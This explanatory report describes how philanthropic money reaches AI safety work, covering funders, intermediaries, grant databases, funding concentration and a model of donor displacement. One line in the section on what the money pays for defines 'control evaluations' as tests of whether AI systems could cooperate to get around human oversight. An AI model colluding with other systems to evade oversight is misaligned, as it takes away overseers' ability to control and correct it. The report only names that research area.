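# How donors allocate money to AI safety, and how information about opportunities affects it

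## How money reaches AI safety work

AI safety funding pays for work meant to reduce catastrophic or existential risk from artificial intelligence. Catastrophic risks include an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon and one that its developers can no longer control. A risk is existential if it threatens human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A few large donors supply most of the philanthropic money, but it seldom goes directly to researchers. An intermediary usually finds the project, questions the people who run it and proposes a sum.

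A funder is the person or institution that provides the money. A grantmaker investigates projects and decides or recommends which ones to fund, usually with someone else's money.

### What the money pays for

Technical research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, or to catch them when they don't. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder, listed 21 research areas in its public call for applications, *Request for Proposals* (2025). They included "control evaluations", which test whether AI systems could work together to get around human oversight, and a group of areas on the inner workings of neural networks. Coefficient offered grants of $50,000 to $5 million, which could cover fees for using AI companies' models, rented computing power, salaries for a project of six months to two years, a new professor's laboratory or a new institute.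 In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation described pressing its strongest grantees to budget for more computing and for higher salaries, so that they can compete for staff.

Policy work spends less on computing and more on people who know governments. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists $500,000 for the research nonprofit FAR.AI to build tests of whether AI models manipulate their users. The European Union's AI Office needs such tests to enforce the EU's AI law. Another $100,000 went to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and press work in defense of the UK's AI safety institutions.

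Donors also fund training, on the theory that the field is short of people. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* lists BlueDot Impact's online courses, the MATS research program in Berkeley and ML4Good's bootcamps as past examples. BlueDot now makes grants too, including up to $200,000 for a person who wants to switch to safety work full-time.

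What counts as AI safety work is a matter of judgment. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance excluded policy projects without major relevance to global catastrophe, even if they might be useful in other ways. Research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally is a borderline case, and some safety funders pay for a little of it.

### Six routes from donor to project

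Coefficient Giving, a foundation that employs its own grantmakers, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. A grant usually begins when a staff member, called the grant investigator, identifies a promising person or group. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the next steps. The investigator has a first conversation and often writes a short note for senior colleagues. The investigation then lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the prospective grantee's time. The investigator writes a fuller case, which senior staff approve or reject. A partner institution makes the payment after legal checks, but the staff's approval is effectively the final decision, since more than 99.5% of the grants they conditionally approved have gone through. The staff and any outside advisers see the proposal. Applicants to the governance call could also let Coefficient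 share their application materials with more than 20 other philanthropists.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who funds what, puts Coefficient's grants at $12,000 to $160 million. For a first grant in governance, Coefficient has typically preferred $200,000 to $2 million a year. Coefficient has also become faster at making grants. By September 2026, a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator, and staff had taken just 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute.

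An adviser to wealthy donors does much the same research, but the donor makes the final decision. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes the process at one large adviser. Longview's staff and its network of experts draw up a longlist, then investigate the best candidates in two stages. If at least two staff members find a project exceptional, Longview recommends it. Instead of an application, the donor usually sees a written report with the argument for the grant, the best case against it, and some numerical predictions that the donor can check later. Longview gives no standard grant size or timetable. Its current options for donors giving more than $100,000 include the private Frontier AI Fund, which supported 18 organizations in its first nine months. Coefficient Giving also advises outside donors, and its *Custom grant portfolios* explains that its recommendations vary according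 to where each donor's money would add most.

In a pooled fund, donors of any size combine their money and the fund's managers decide where it goes. EA Funds, which runs several such funds, opened the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026, and anyone may apply. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000. The stated response time is six to eight weeks, although the application form warns of delays. The new fund had not made any grants public by November 1, so the Founders Pledge fund behind the British polling grant above is a better current example. In the same half-year, it gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition for a public dashboard where people can compare test results across AI models.

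Donors who give to a pooled fund trust the particular people who manage it. The new fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), whose managers chose to close it when they stepped back. They reasoned in the LTFF's *Closing the LTFF* that donors had trusted them in particular to use the money as intended.

Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund gives people who couldn't hire an adviser the benefit of Longview's research. In November 2025, Longview reported that the fund had raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors that year, or about $690 each, and had made six grants. It isn't practical for someone giving a few hundred dollars to investigate an organization's budget, its track record and the chance that someone else will fund it. Longview's grantmakers can do this once for all the donors. They also decide how much to give, and the amounts vary. In 2024, Longview gave $50,000 toward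 unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese and $733,000 to six European groups working on the EU's AI law.

Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, with September 30, 2026 as the deadline for donations. Longview said that a public fund takes sustained attention, while its own strength is advising major donors. (In the same notice, it reports "more than 2,000 donors" since 2022, so the 2025 figure may be a running total.) It pointed small donors to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, though it had not evaluated that fund in depth. Longview's personal advice is for people who give at least $1 million a year, and Coefficient looks for partners who give more than $250,000 a year.

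A regrantor is someone who receives a budget from a funder and makes grants from it at their own discretion. Manifund, a platform for public funding proposals, runs the best-known regranting program. Its *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and proposes starting budgets of about $100,000 each. Each regrantor decides without a committee, and anyone can read the proposals. Manifund argues that every grantmaker sees only some of the opportunities, so a part-time regrantor with unusual contacts will notice a few good projects that the professionals miss. For example, the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch currently leads the Falcon Fund, which mostly offers grants of $25,000 to $150,000 and aims to decide within about a week. It had given $140,000 across five grants by late September 2026.

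In a shared grant round, several funders, or several advisers to one funder, consider the same applications. Evaluators rate the projects, and an algorithm uses their ratings to propose how to divide the money, but the funders make the final decision. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has organized Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's giving since 2019, calls its evaluators "recommenders." It may share applications with its advisers, anyone else it enlists, and other funders. A round takes six to eight months. The main 2026 round closed to applicants on April 22 and produced recommendations on September 30 for 115 grants, averaging about $550,000 each. Applicants who can't wait may get a smaller "speculation grant" from one of roughly 40 people with budgets for the purpose.

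A newer shared funding round is meant to shorten the wait. Oliver Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) promised decisions two months after the deadline and let every participating funder see all applications before committing any money. A funder can follow an evaluator's choices, pick projects personally or drop out. For urgent cases, funders can give chosen "direct grantors" a budget to spend immediately, and the next round repays that budget if it funds the same project. In the first round, the funders collectively agreed to give $275,000 to Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company.

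The shortest route is a direct gift to a listed project. The donor reads a public proposal, decides alone and pays, so the only delay is the time the donor takes. On Manifund, about 167 projects received some $7 million in the first ten months of 2026, roughly $42,000 each, though that includes regrantors' money. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund led by the investor JueYan Zhang, gives there regularly and made 28 grants averaging about $99,000 over the same months. The figures don't show whether Zhang found the projects on the site or only used it to pay them.

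Many organizations receive money through several routes at once. FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that its 2025 funding commitments came from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others. The Founders Pledge grant followed in 2026.

### Open applications and proactive search

The routes differ in who initiates contact. Some funders accept applications from anyone. The application form for BlueDot's smallest grants, of up to $20,000, takes about 15 minutes to complete, and applicants get a decision in five days on average. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin asks for a proposal of one to three pages and aims to respond within 21 days.

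Others look for grantees themselves. The Astralis Foundation, a British nonprofit that pools money from more than a dozen donors, doesn't accept unsolicited requests. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, can be reached by email but doesn't answer most proposals. Zhang's fund has no application form, and Manifund suggests that applicants try posting a proposal on its own site. Applicants therefore can't tell whether a fund is open to proposals from the fact that it pools money.

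Coefficient both answers applications and looks for gaps to fill, and it has been moving toward the second approach. It closed its governance call in January 2026 to free staff for this work. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* explains that for most of the activities that Coefficient and other funders want, no promising application ever arrives. So its staff decide what ought to exist, find a founder and help start the organization. In Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff member Luke Muehlhauser concedes that this takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications.

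EA Funds takes the opposite view. It expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to projects its managers would never have known to ask for, and only an open application form can bring those in. I think these positions conflict less than they seem to.

When a foundation searches for work to fund, it can look only for things its staff have already thought of. Open applications can bring in other ideas, but only from people who have already thought of applying.

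Newcomers with money to give can't see most of the choices under either method. When a grantmaker finds a project privately, there may be no public request before the grant, and sometimes no organization either. Longview sends the reports of its private funds to the donors and doesn't publish them. Even open applications normally go to the funder's staff or to the members of a shared round, so outsiders can't browse the projects that still need money. The organizations they can see are those with a website and someone to write fundraising appeals. EA Funds argues that donors working alone therefore tend to fund whatever is easiest to find, and that this is often what least needs more money. It made this argument while raising money for its own fund, though it also acknowledged that some well-connected donors may do better than a fund.

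### Four terms for judging a gift

A research group's funding gap is the money it could still use well after counting what it has and what others are likely to give. For example, if a group needs $400,000 for the coming year, has $250,000 in the bank, and will probably get $100,000 from a foundation, its funding gap is $50,000.

Marginal value is the good that the next dollar would do. It can be far below the average value per dollar. For example, a project's first $250,000 may pay for the lead researcher and its last $50,000 for a conference.

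The counterfactual effect of a gift is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If the foundation would have covered the $150,000 anyway, a donor's $50,000 changes little for the group, and the gift's effect depends on what the foundation does with the money it saves.

A theory of impact is a project's stated account of how its work will lower risk, step by step. For example, a group might plan to build a test for deception and persuade an AI company to adopt it, so that the company doesn't release a model that fails. Coefficient calls this a "theory of change" and puts it first among the criteria in its governance call.

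A funding gap can persist even at a group that every grantmaker admires. Muehlhauser gave four reasons why Coefficient might leave one open. The group may want money from other sources to avoid depending on Coefficient, or its extra spending may do some good but less than Coefficient's other options. It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, before anyone had time to look again. Or it may be waiting for an investigator to become available. The value of filling the gap depends heavily on which reason applies, and a donor can't tell that from the gap alone.

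## What grant records show about size, concentration and gaps

Most of what outsiders know about the amount of AI safety funding comes from funders' published grant lists. To estimate a total, a researcher collects the lists, keeps the grants that count as AI safety, removes payments between funders, and adds up the rest by year. Each step requires judgment, and different choices can change the total by hundreds of millions of dollars.

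The fullest current count of AI safety funding is Manifund's bulletin of November 1, 2026. Its 13 rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals leave out government spending and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Manifund also left out some corporate pledges, such as NVIDIA's promise of computing power worth $250 million over five years for safety and security research in the UK.

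### How compilers build a total

Coefficient Giving matters most to the result, and two sources give different figures for its 2025 funding. Manifund got $409 million by adding up two of the foundation's public lists, with $324.3 million from its AI fund and $85.0 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks more broadly. Coefficient Giving's own figure is $351 million, for "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding". Manifund's total probably includes some work unrelated to AI, while Coefficient's may exclude AI policy, which its description doesn't mention.

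The public lists are also incomplete. In the fall of 2026 they lacked three AI grants that Coefficient had already announced: $160 million for a new alignment research organization called Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research, and the $10 million for Tsimerman's institute. Together, these roughly equal the $240.6 million that the AI fund's list showed for 2026. In August, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI work, more than both lists showed for the year so far and slightly more than its own total for 2025. The grant counts don't match either. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the technical safety team made more than 200 grants in 2025, but the list for the entire AI fund has 189.

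Funders often publish grants months after making them, so the latest year tends to look too small. In *Historical EA funding data*, Jacco (2025) added up grants from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The totals appeared to show a steady decline since 2022. Readers pointed out that GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, expected to grant $350 million in 2025, about $155 million more than Jacco had estimated by doubling the grants listed up to June. One reader also noted that Coefficient's database might be missing up to half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Jacco added the missing data and withdrew the conclusion that funding had steadily declined.

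Older entries change too. In the two weeks to October 1, 2026, the 2025 total on Coefficient's list for catastrophic risks fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because staff had changed the date or category of some grants.

Double counting is a smaller problem, because the rows for BlueDot Impact, Manifund and the new Transformative AI Fund together make up only about 1% of the 2026 total. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years in 2025, and BlueDot now makes its own grants, so some of the same dollars can appear in both Coefficient's row and BlueDot's. Similarly, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund supplied about 39% of the money donated on Manifund in the first ten months of 2026.

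A bigger difficulty is that "grant" can mean money announced, approved or paid. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programs by late September 2026. By then it had approved agreements for more than $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million. The trade publication Inside Philanthropy reported these figures, and Manifund cites them.

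Totals based on grant announcements can overstate how much money researchers got to spend. The Future Fund, which drew its money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, awarded roughly $32 million for AI safety between February and August 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund shut down, and many recipients of its later grants had to return the money.

Some spending may appear under another cause. Coefficient has begun investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. By default, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial stake in companies its policy work might affect. The grant list could therefore show a gift to a malaria charity when the money went to an AI company.

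### Trace and other databases

Manifund launched Trace, a searchable database of individual grants, in August 2026. *Announcing Trace* (2026) reported that it covered $2.8 billion from more than 700 funders. By November 1 it covered $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants. The increase may include old records as well as new gifts, so it doesn't measure growth in giving.

Trace takes data from about two dozen sources, including funders' websites, US tax filings and recipients' own announcements. Where a funder reports nothing, Manifund adds a rough estimate and marks it as one. AI software assigns most of the cause-area labels, and Manifund warns that some may be wrong.

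The Tactical Opportunities Fund shows how heavily grant data can depend on estimates. Trace puts the fund's 2026 giving at $25 million, while the bulletin from the same organization puts it at $40 million, based on private communications. Individual grants account for only 9% of the $47 million that Trace attributes to the fund since it began.

The bulletin's totals for 2025 and 2026 add up to $2.4 billion, equal to nearly 70% of what Trace records for all years. The comparison is loose because the $2.4 billion includes money that funders only expect to give. Still, it suggests that most of the field's philanthropic money arrived very recently.

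Several other databases cover similar ground. *EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) introduced a site that a script can refresh in seconds. On the first day, a user noticed that it listed no Coefficient grants since September, although Coefficient's own pages did. Another user suspected that the smallest entries were errors in reading the data rather than grants. Foerster fixed both problems within days. Users can easily spot such mistakes in a public database, but only if they have another source to compare it with.

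### Why older estimates don't compare well

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put spending at $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at two institutes, and $6.56 million in 2016. The original forecast for 2017 was $10.5 million, which its author called a very loose guess. People sometimes quote about $9 million instead.

Manifund's total for 2025 is more than 80 times the 2016 figure, but the two measure different things. The 2017 study included companies' spending on safety researchers, estimated at roughly $300,000 each, and tried to count money when organizations spent it. Manifund excludes companies' own spending and mostly counts money when a funder commits it, which can be years earlier. According to the study, dollars are also a poor measure of effort, because a researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI might cost ten times as much without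 doing ten times the work.

Even recent estimates of AI safety funding disagree. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times the philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI in 2024. Manifund's total for 2025 falls in the same range, although Coefficient's own AI giving more than doubled between those years. The two estimates almost certainly define the field differently. A single funder's own figures are a safer way to track growth. Coefficient reports giving $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to give more than $1 billion in 2026.

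### How concentrated the money is

The table gives the bulletin's figures in millions of dollars and each row's share of the expected 2026 total. A dash means Manifund had no figure.

| Funder or intermediary | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Share of 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 54.0% | Staff member's forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 13.5% | Manifund's estimate |
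| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 10.8% | Target on a web page since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 5.4% | Upper limit of its plan for all causes |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | 5.4% | Plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 3.5% | Results of its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2.4% | Its own forecast for one round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 2.2% | Private communications |
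| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 1.1% | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | 0.6% | Ten months of grants, scaled up |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | 10 | 0.5% | Estimate from a multi-year pledge |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | 0.4% | Ten months of donations, scaled up |
| Transformative AI Fund (LTFF in 2025) | 1.2 | 4 | 0.2% | Manifund's estimate |

Coefficient's share falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, even though its giving more than doubles. A standard way to turn such shares into a single measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index. Write each funder's share as a fraction, square it, and add up the squares:

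H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 if a single funder gives everything and approaches 0 if many funders give equal small amounts. Because the shares are squared, large ones count disproportionately. For 2026, the index is about 0.33, of which Coefficient contributes 0.292, the OpenAI Foundation 0.018, Longview 0.012 and the other ten rows together 0.008.

Its inverse, 1/H, is the "effective number" of funders, meaning the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same index. For 2026 it is about 3.0, so the field is about as concentrated as one with three equal funders, although the table has 13 rows. The index for 2025 is 0.54, which gives an effective number of about 1.85.

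Much of the apparent improvement depends on grants that public records don't yet confirm. In June, the OpenAI Foundation was still finalizing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, and by November 1 it hadn't published a list of them. Excluding the foundation's row raises Coefficient's share of the 2026 total to 62% and lowers the effective number to 2.4.

Forecasts for the other rows have also changed sharply. In a summer 2026 version of the bulletin, Manifund expected $350 million from Longview. It got this figure by doubling the half-year increase in the running total on Longview's website, which had grown from $89 million to $266 million. Its forecast is now $200 million. Over the same months, it raised its forecast for the Survival and Flourishing Fund from $30 million to $64 million.

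Coefficient's own forecasts have been no more accurate. In March 2026 its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time creating new organizations that could grow later. By September, the foundation was on course to almost triple its AI giving.

The AI figure in this row is, if anything, too low. In September, Coefficient put AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at more than $1 billion, and counted more than $150 million for biosecurity separately. The figure would be too high if the $1 billion were for catastrophic risks in general, as Manifund's profile of Coefficient describes it.

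Another flaw is that not all the rows are funders. Dustin Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and tentatively offered about $5 million for the first Lightcone round. Adding both sums to Coefficient's row brings the share of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna to about 56% and the effective number to 2.9. The correction is small because the two sums total only about $34 million, compared with $1 billion.

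Conversely, Longview and Astralis each direct money from many donors, so treating each as a single funder makes the ownership of the money look more concentrated than it is. Coefficient advises dozens of outside funders whose gifts don't appear in its row. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving expected Good Ventures (Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation) to provide the $1 billion and other donors to add to it. An effective number of three is a reasonable description of how few institutions choose where the money goes, but a worse description of how many people provide it.

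### Work that the largest funder left out

When a single foundation provides most of the money, its exclusions can leave whole kinds of work short of funding. In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several areas that together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. It said that expansion had overstretched its leaders, and that they wanted fewer strategies that they believed in more strongly. Good Ventures made the decision itself rather than leaving it to the staff at Coefficient (then Open Philanthropy), and said it was not a judgment on the value of the work.

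Five percent of a very large budget can still be most of what a small area receives. Benjamin Todd (2024), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, described the effects after serving as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By Todd's count, Good Ventures had stopped funding:

- many Republican-leaning think tanks
- research on whether AI systems might be sentient, and on regulating explosive economic growth
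- organizations in the rationality community, which grew up around the website LessWrong
- outreach to high school students

Other groups were short of money for different reasons. Many think tanks outside the United States didn't want to seem to be under American influence. Foundations can't legally contribute to political campaigns. Technical research nonprofits did get grants, but Todd thought Open Philanthropy was probably giving them too little because it had trouble hiring grantmakers.

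Todd guessed that organizations in many of these categories could reach only about 25% of the available philanthropic money, and estimated that in the 2024 round they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher. The bar is how much good per dollar a funder must expect from a project before making a grant, so a higher bar means rejecting projects that would have won money in a better-funded area. The fund gave out more than $19 million in that round, above its target of $5 million to $15 million, but Todd still saw good projects go underfunded.

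These are one evaluator's estimates from one round, and the categories are Todd's own. But Coefficient later made a similar claim in its 2025 call for more funders, saying it could typically offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It didn't publish the calculation, and it was trying to recruit donors. Still, a foundation has little reason to exaggerate how much good work its main backer leaves unfunded.

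Coefficient argues, in part, that it matters who gives the money. Conservative donors give a conservative policy group credibility, and European donors do the same for a group working on European policy. Many grantees also want less than half of their money to come from Good Ventures. If a group caps that share at half, each dollar from someone else lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures. An outside gift can then increase the group's funding by more than the gift itself, provided Good Ventures would have given more if the cap allowed it.

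Some of the gaps have narrowed since 2024. Coefficient admitted that it had been slow to expand technical safety research, then raised its grants for this work from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Astralis now pays for AI governance work in Europe and Asia. It planned to reach about $100 million in 2026.

Good Ventures has also relaxed some of its restrictions. Berger's *Linkpost* about the 2024 decision points to an update of October 1, 2025, in which Berger reported that Good Ventures would again consider work on the moral status of AI systems and would consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy groups case by case. The call for more funders, published the next day, still listed conservative groups as a possible poor fit for Good Ventures.

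Moskovitz has funded another neglected area, this time through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Todd had cited most work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act, as an example of what Open Philanthropy considered below its funding bar. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grant list includes $37,000 from Jaan Tallinn and $166,000 from Moskovitz for technical research at the Agent Foundations Field Network.

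Todd's list therefore needs updating before a donor uses it to find current gaps. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has published lists of projects that its evaluators would have supported with a larger budget, including *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). Todd found the 2024 version useful for ideas but not very reliable, because evaluators had thought less carefully about money they didn't expect to hand out.

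### The market for small grants

Grant size creates a different kind of gap. Coefficient's listed grants averaged about $1.8 million in 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's averaged about $390,000. Todd argued that a foundation as large and busy as Open Philanthropy would easily miss new organizations that needed less than $250,000. Smaller donors could find these organizations first and refer the best ones to the foundation.

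For years, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) did much of this work. Through 2024, it made 100 to 200 grants a year, worth about $5 million to $6 million annually. In 2025 it made 20, worth $1.2 million. Its public database lists 13 grants for 2026, worth $690,000, although EA Funds' chart shows 18, worth $1.5 million. The fund's managers announced its closure in August 2026.

*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives one outgoing manager's reasons for closing the fund. Other funders had started making many small grants, and the managers had other projects that seemed more valuable. Some of the grants this manager liked best also caused legal or reputational trouble for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. Grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to politics took a disproportionate amount of time, and the manager had begun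 to avoid some of them, which created gaps unrelated to the donors' views or the projects' merits.

The LTFF had about $3.7 million left and set aside roughly $2.8 million of it for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million to start the Transformative AI Fund. Donors also lost a track record they could consult. Giving What We Can, which evaluates funds for donors, says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it won't rely on its assessment of the LTFF when judging the new fund, because the team and scope have changed.

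BlueDot's grantmaking has grown quickly. It made 17 small grants in 2025, worth less than $10,000 in total. By November 1, 2026, it had given away $9.15 million in 1,276 grants, nearly all of them that year. It has made far more grants than any other funder in the bulletin, but they account for 0.6% of the expected total by value.

BlueDot has only partly taken the LTFF's place. Its 1,181 rapid grants average just under $3,000, enough for an event or a short project. Its 95 grants for people changing careers average about $59,000, which is closer to what the LTFF used to give. Its newer seed grants, of $20,000 to $200,000, are meant for new organizations, but BlueDot publishes no total for them. BlueDot also relies partly on the largest funder, Coefficient, which gave $25.6 million of the $71 million BlueDot has raised, more than a third. In September 2026, Coefficient also transferred its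 career-transition program to BlueDot, with a grant to support it.

Regrantors cover part of the same range. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants totaling $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000 each. The total is less than the LTFF used to give in a typical year.

### Why the records don't explain the choices

A grant list usually shows the recipient, amount, date and a brief description of the purpose. It leaves out rejected applicants, the other projects the grantmaker considered and the advice that decided the outcome. The LTFF's database would show the same sudden drop to 20 grants whether applications had fallen sharply, donors had left or the managers had been busy with other work. When grants to a think tank stop, the list can't show whether the funder lost confidence in the group or stopped funding the think tank's whole field, as Good Ventures did in 2024.

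This makes it hard to tell from the records whether one gift led to another. In August 2023, four Manifund regrantors gave $143,000 to launch a research group called Timaeus, which grew and later merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient's $160 million. Manifund presents this as a success for regranting, and it may well be one, since the dates fit. But to judge what the first grant achieved, a donor would need to know whether Timaeus could have found $143,000 elsewhere in 2023, and whether its work influenced Coefficient's decision to back Resolution. Coefficient's announcement describes the Resolution grant as support for a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving and doesn't mention Timaeus.

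## What donors need to know, in theory

Whether Timaeus could have raised its first $143,000 elsewhere is a question about the past, but donors face the same question before every gift. When a donor gives a project a dollar, other funders may respond by giving that project less. Displacement, written d, is the share of the gift that this response cancels out. The project keeps 1 − d of the dollar, and the other funders have d left to spend elsewhere. Write v_A for the project's marginal value and v_B for the marginal value of whatever the other funders support instead. The gift is then worth:

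value per dollar = (1 − d)·v_A + d·v_B

Suppose v_B is 2 units of good per dollar, and a donor is choosing between a well-known research lab and an obscure policy group. The lab would do 5 units of good with its next dollar, but it is popular with funders, so d is 0.8. A dollar given to the lab is therefore worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6 units. The policy group would do 3.5 units of good with its next dollar, but hardly anyone else is considering it, so d is 0.1. A dollar given to the policy group is worth 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.35 units, so the donor does more good by giving to the policy group, even though the lab would do more with its next dollar.

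The lab would be the better choice if its d were below 0.55, so the donor only needs a good idea of whether d is above or below that figure.

The same example can be used to estimate the value of learning the lab's d before giving. Suppose the donor thinks d is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.8. A gift to the lab is then worth 3.65 on average, and an uninformed donor would choose it. A donor who first learned the true figure would choose the lab if d is 0.1, for a value of 4.7, and the policy group if d is 0.8, for a value of 3.35. This raises the average to about 4.03, a 10% improvement, which would justify weeks of research before a gift of $1 million but hardly a phone call before a gift of $1,000.

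GiveWell does a calculation of this form for global health grants. *The fungibility question* compares a program of seasonal malaria medicine in two places. GiveWell estimated a 20% chance that one of two large malaria funders would pay for the program in Sokoto State, Nigeria, if GiveWell didn't, and a 65% chance in Togo. It valued the Global Fund's alternative spending at about 14% of the malaria program's value. If the program is worth 1 per dollar and the 14% applies to both funders, a grant is worth 0.83 per dollar in Sokoto and 0.44 in Togo, so displacement alone makes the Nigerian grant almost twice as good. GiveWell's full estimates, which also reflect other differences, were about 30 times the value of giving people cash in Sokoto and 11 times in Togo.

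When a reader asked where the probabilities came from, a GiveWell employee replied that they were "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell has occasionally checked such guesses by finding out whether programs it turned down got money elsewhere. AI safety funders could do the same with applicants they reject.

Displacement can also be negative, as when a grantee caps Good Ventures' share of its budget at half, so each outside dollar allows Good Ventures to give another. Then d is −1, and a dollar for the lab is worth 2 × 5 − 2 = 8. The 2 subtracted is the value of what Good Ventures would otherwise have done with its dollar.

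### The facts behind each term

The project's marginal value, v_A, depends first on its theory of impact. The donor needs to know how likely each step in that theory is and which step the money would help with. The team's track record is evidence about whether it can carry out those steps.

Budget scenarios show what a group would do with more money. For example, a group might have plans for budgets of $200,000, $300,000 and $500,000. The first $200,000 would pay for two researchers, the next $100,000 for an engineer, and the last $200,000 for a bigger office. Someone giving $100,000 needs to know which of these the gift would help pay for, and that depends on how much other donors give.

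The risk of harm can matter more than any of these factors. A clumsy lobbying campaign might turn legislators against safety rules, and a research paper might teach people how to misuse a model. A project with a 90% chance of doing 5 units of good per dollar and a 10% chance of doing 20 units of harm per dollar has an expected value of only 2.5 units of good per dollar.

To estimate d, a donor needs to know the group's runway (how long it can operate on the money it has) and its pending funding applications. A group with 18 months of runway and two promising applications will probably find the money later. A group with two months left may close before a foundation can decide, although donors may quickly rescue a popular group that is in trouble.

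The applicant knows the runway and budgets, but only the other funders know whether they intend to pay. No one can work out d without information from both, which is the basic reason to share it.

v_B is the hardest term to observe because it depends on what another funder would do with money it hasn't spent. According to Coefficient, outside donors' gifts do 2 to 5 times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grants. If this is right, a gift that only frees up Good Ventures' money loses 50% to 80% of its value.

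The freed money may also arrive late. Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more to organizations than money in two years because they need time to hire and plan. It names staff time as the main limit on its own expansion. *Calculating how much small donors funge* includes a toy model of the extreme case, in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before a large funder has spent its fortune. If the funder planned to spend evenly over 20 years and AGI arrived after five, three-quarters of the freed money would come too late. In the example above, v_B would drop from 2 to 0.5, and a gift to the lab would be worth 1.4 instead of 2.6. A foundation that is almost tripling its AI giving in a year probably spends freed money much sooner than a funder on a 20-year schedule.

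### Who pays when several funders could

GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) describes two donors who are each willing to fill the same charity's whole funding gap. Each would rather the other filled it, because that leaves their own money for a second choice.

Suppose, for example, that the shared favorite has a funding gap of $100,000 and each of the two donors has $100,000 to give. Each donor values a dollar at 5 if it goes to the favorite, 3 if it goes to their own second choice and 1 if it goes to the other donor's second choice. Money the favorite receives beyond its gap adds no value. The table gives the value of each outcome in units of $100,000.

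| What happens | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Both fund the favorite in full | 5 | 5 |
| Only Alice funds it | 6 | 8 |
| Only Bob funds it | 8 | 6 |
| Neither funds it | 4 | 4 |
| Each pays half | 7 | 7 |

Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* warns that two donors with the same favorite may each leave it to the other, so that neither pays. Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, describes the opposite mistake in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), where he says it is "not unheard of" for two grantmakers to write large checks to the same organization and fund it twice over.

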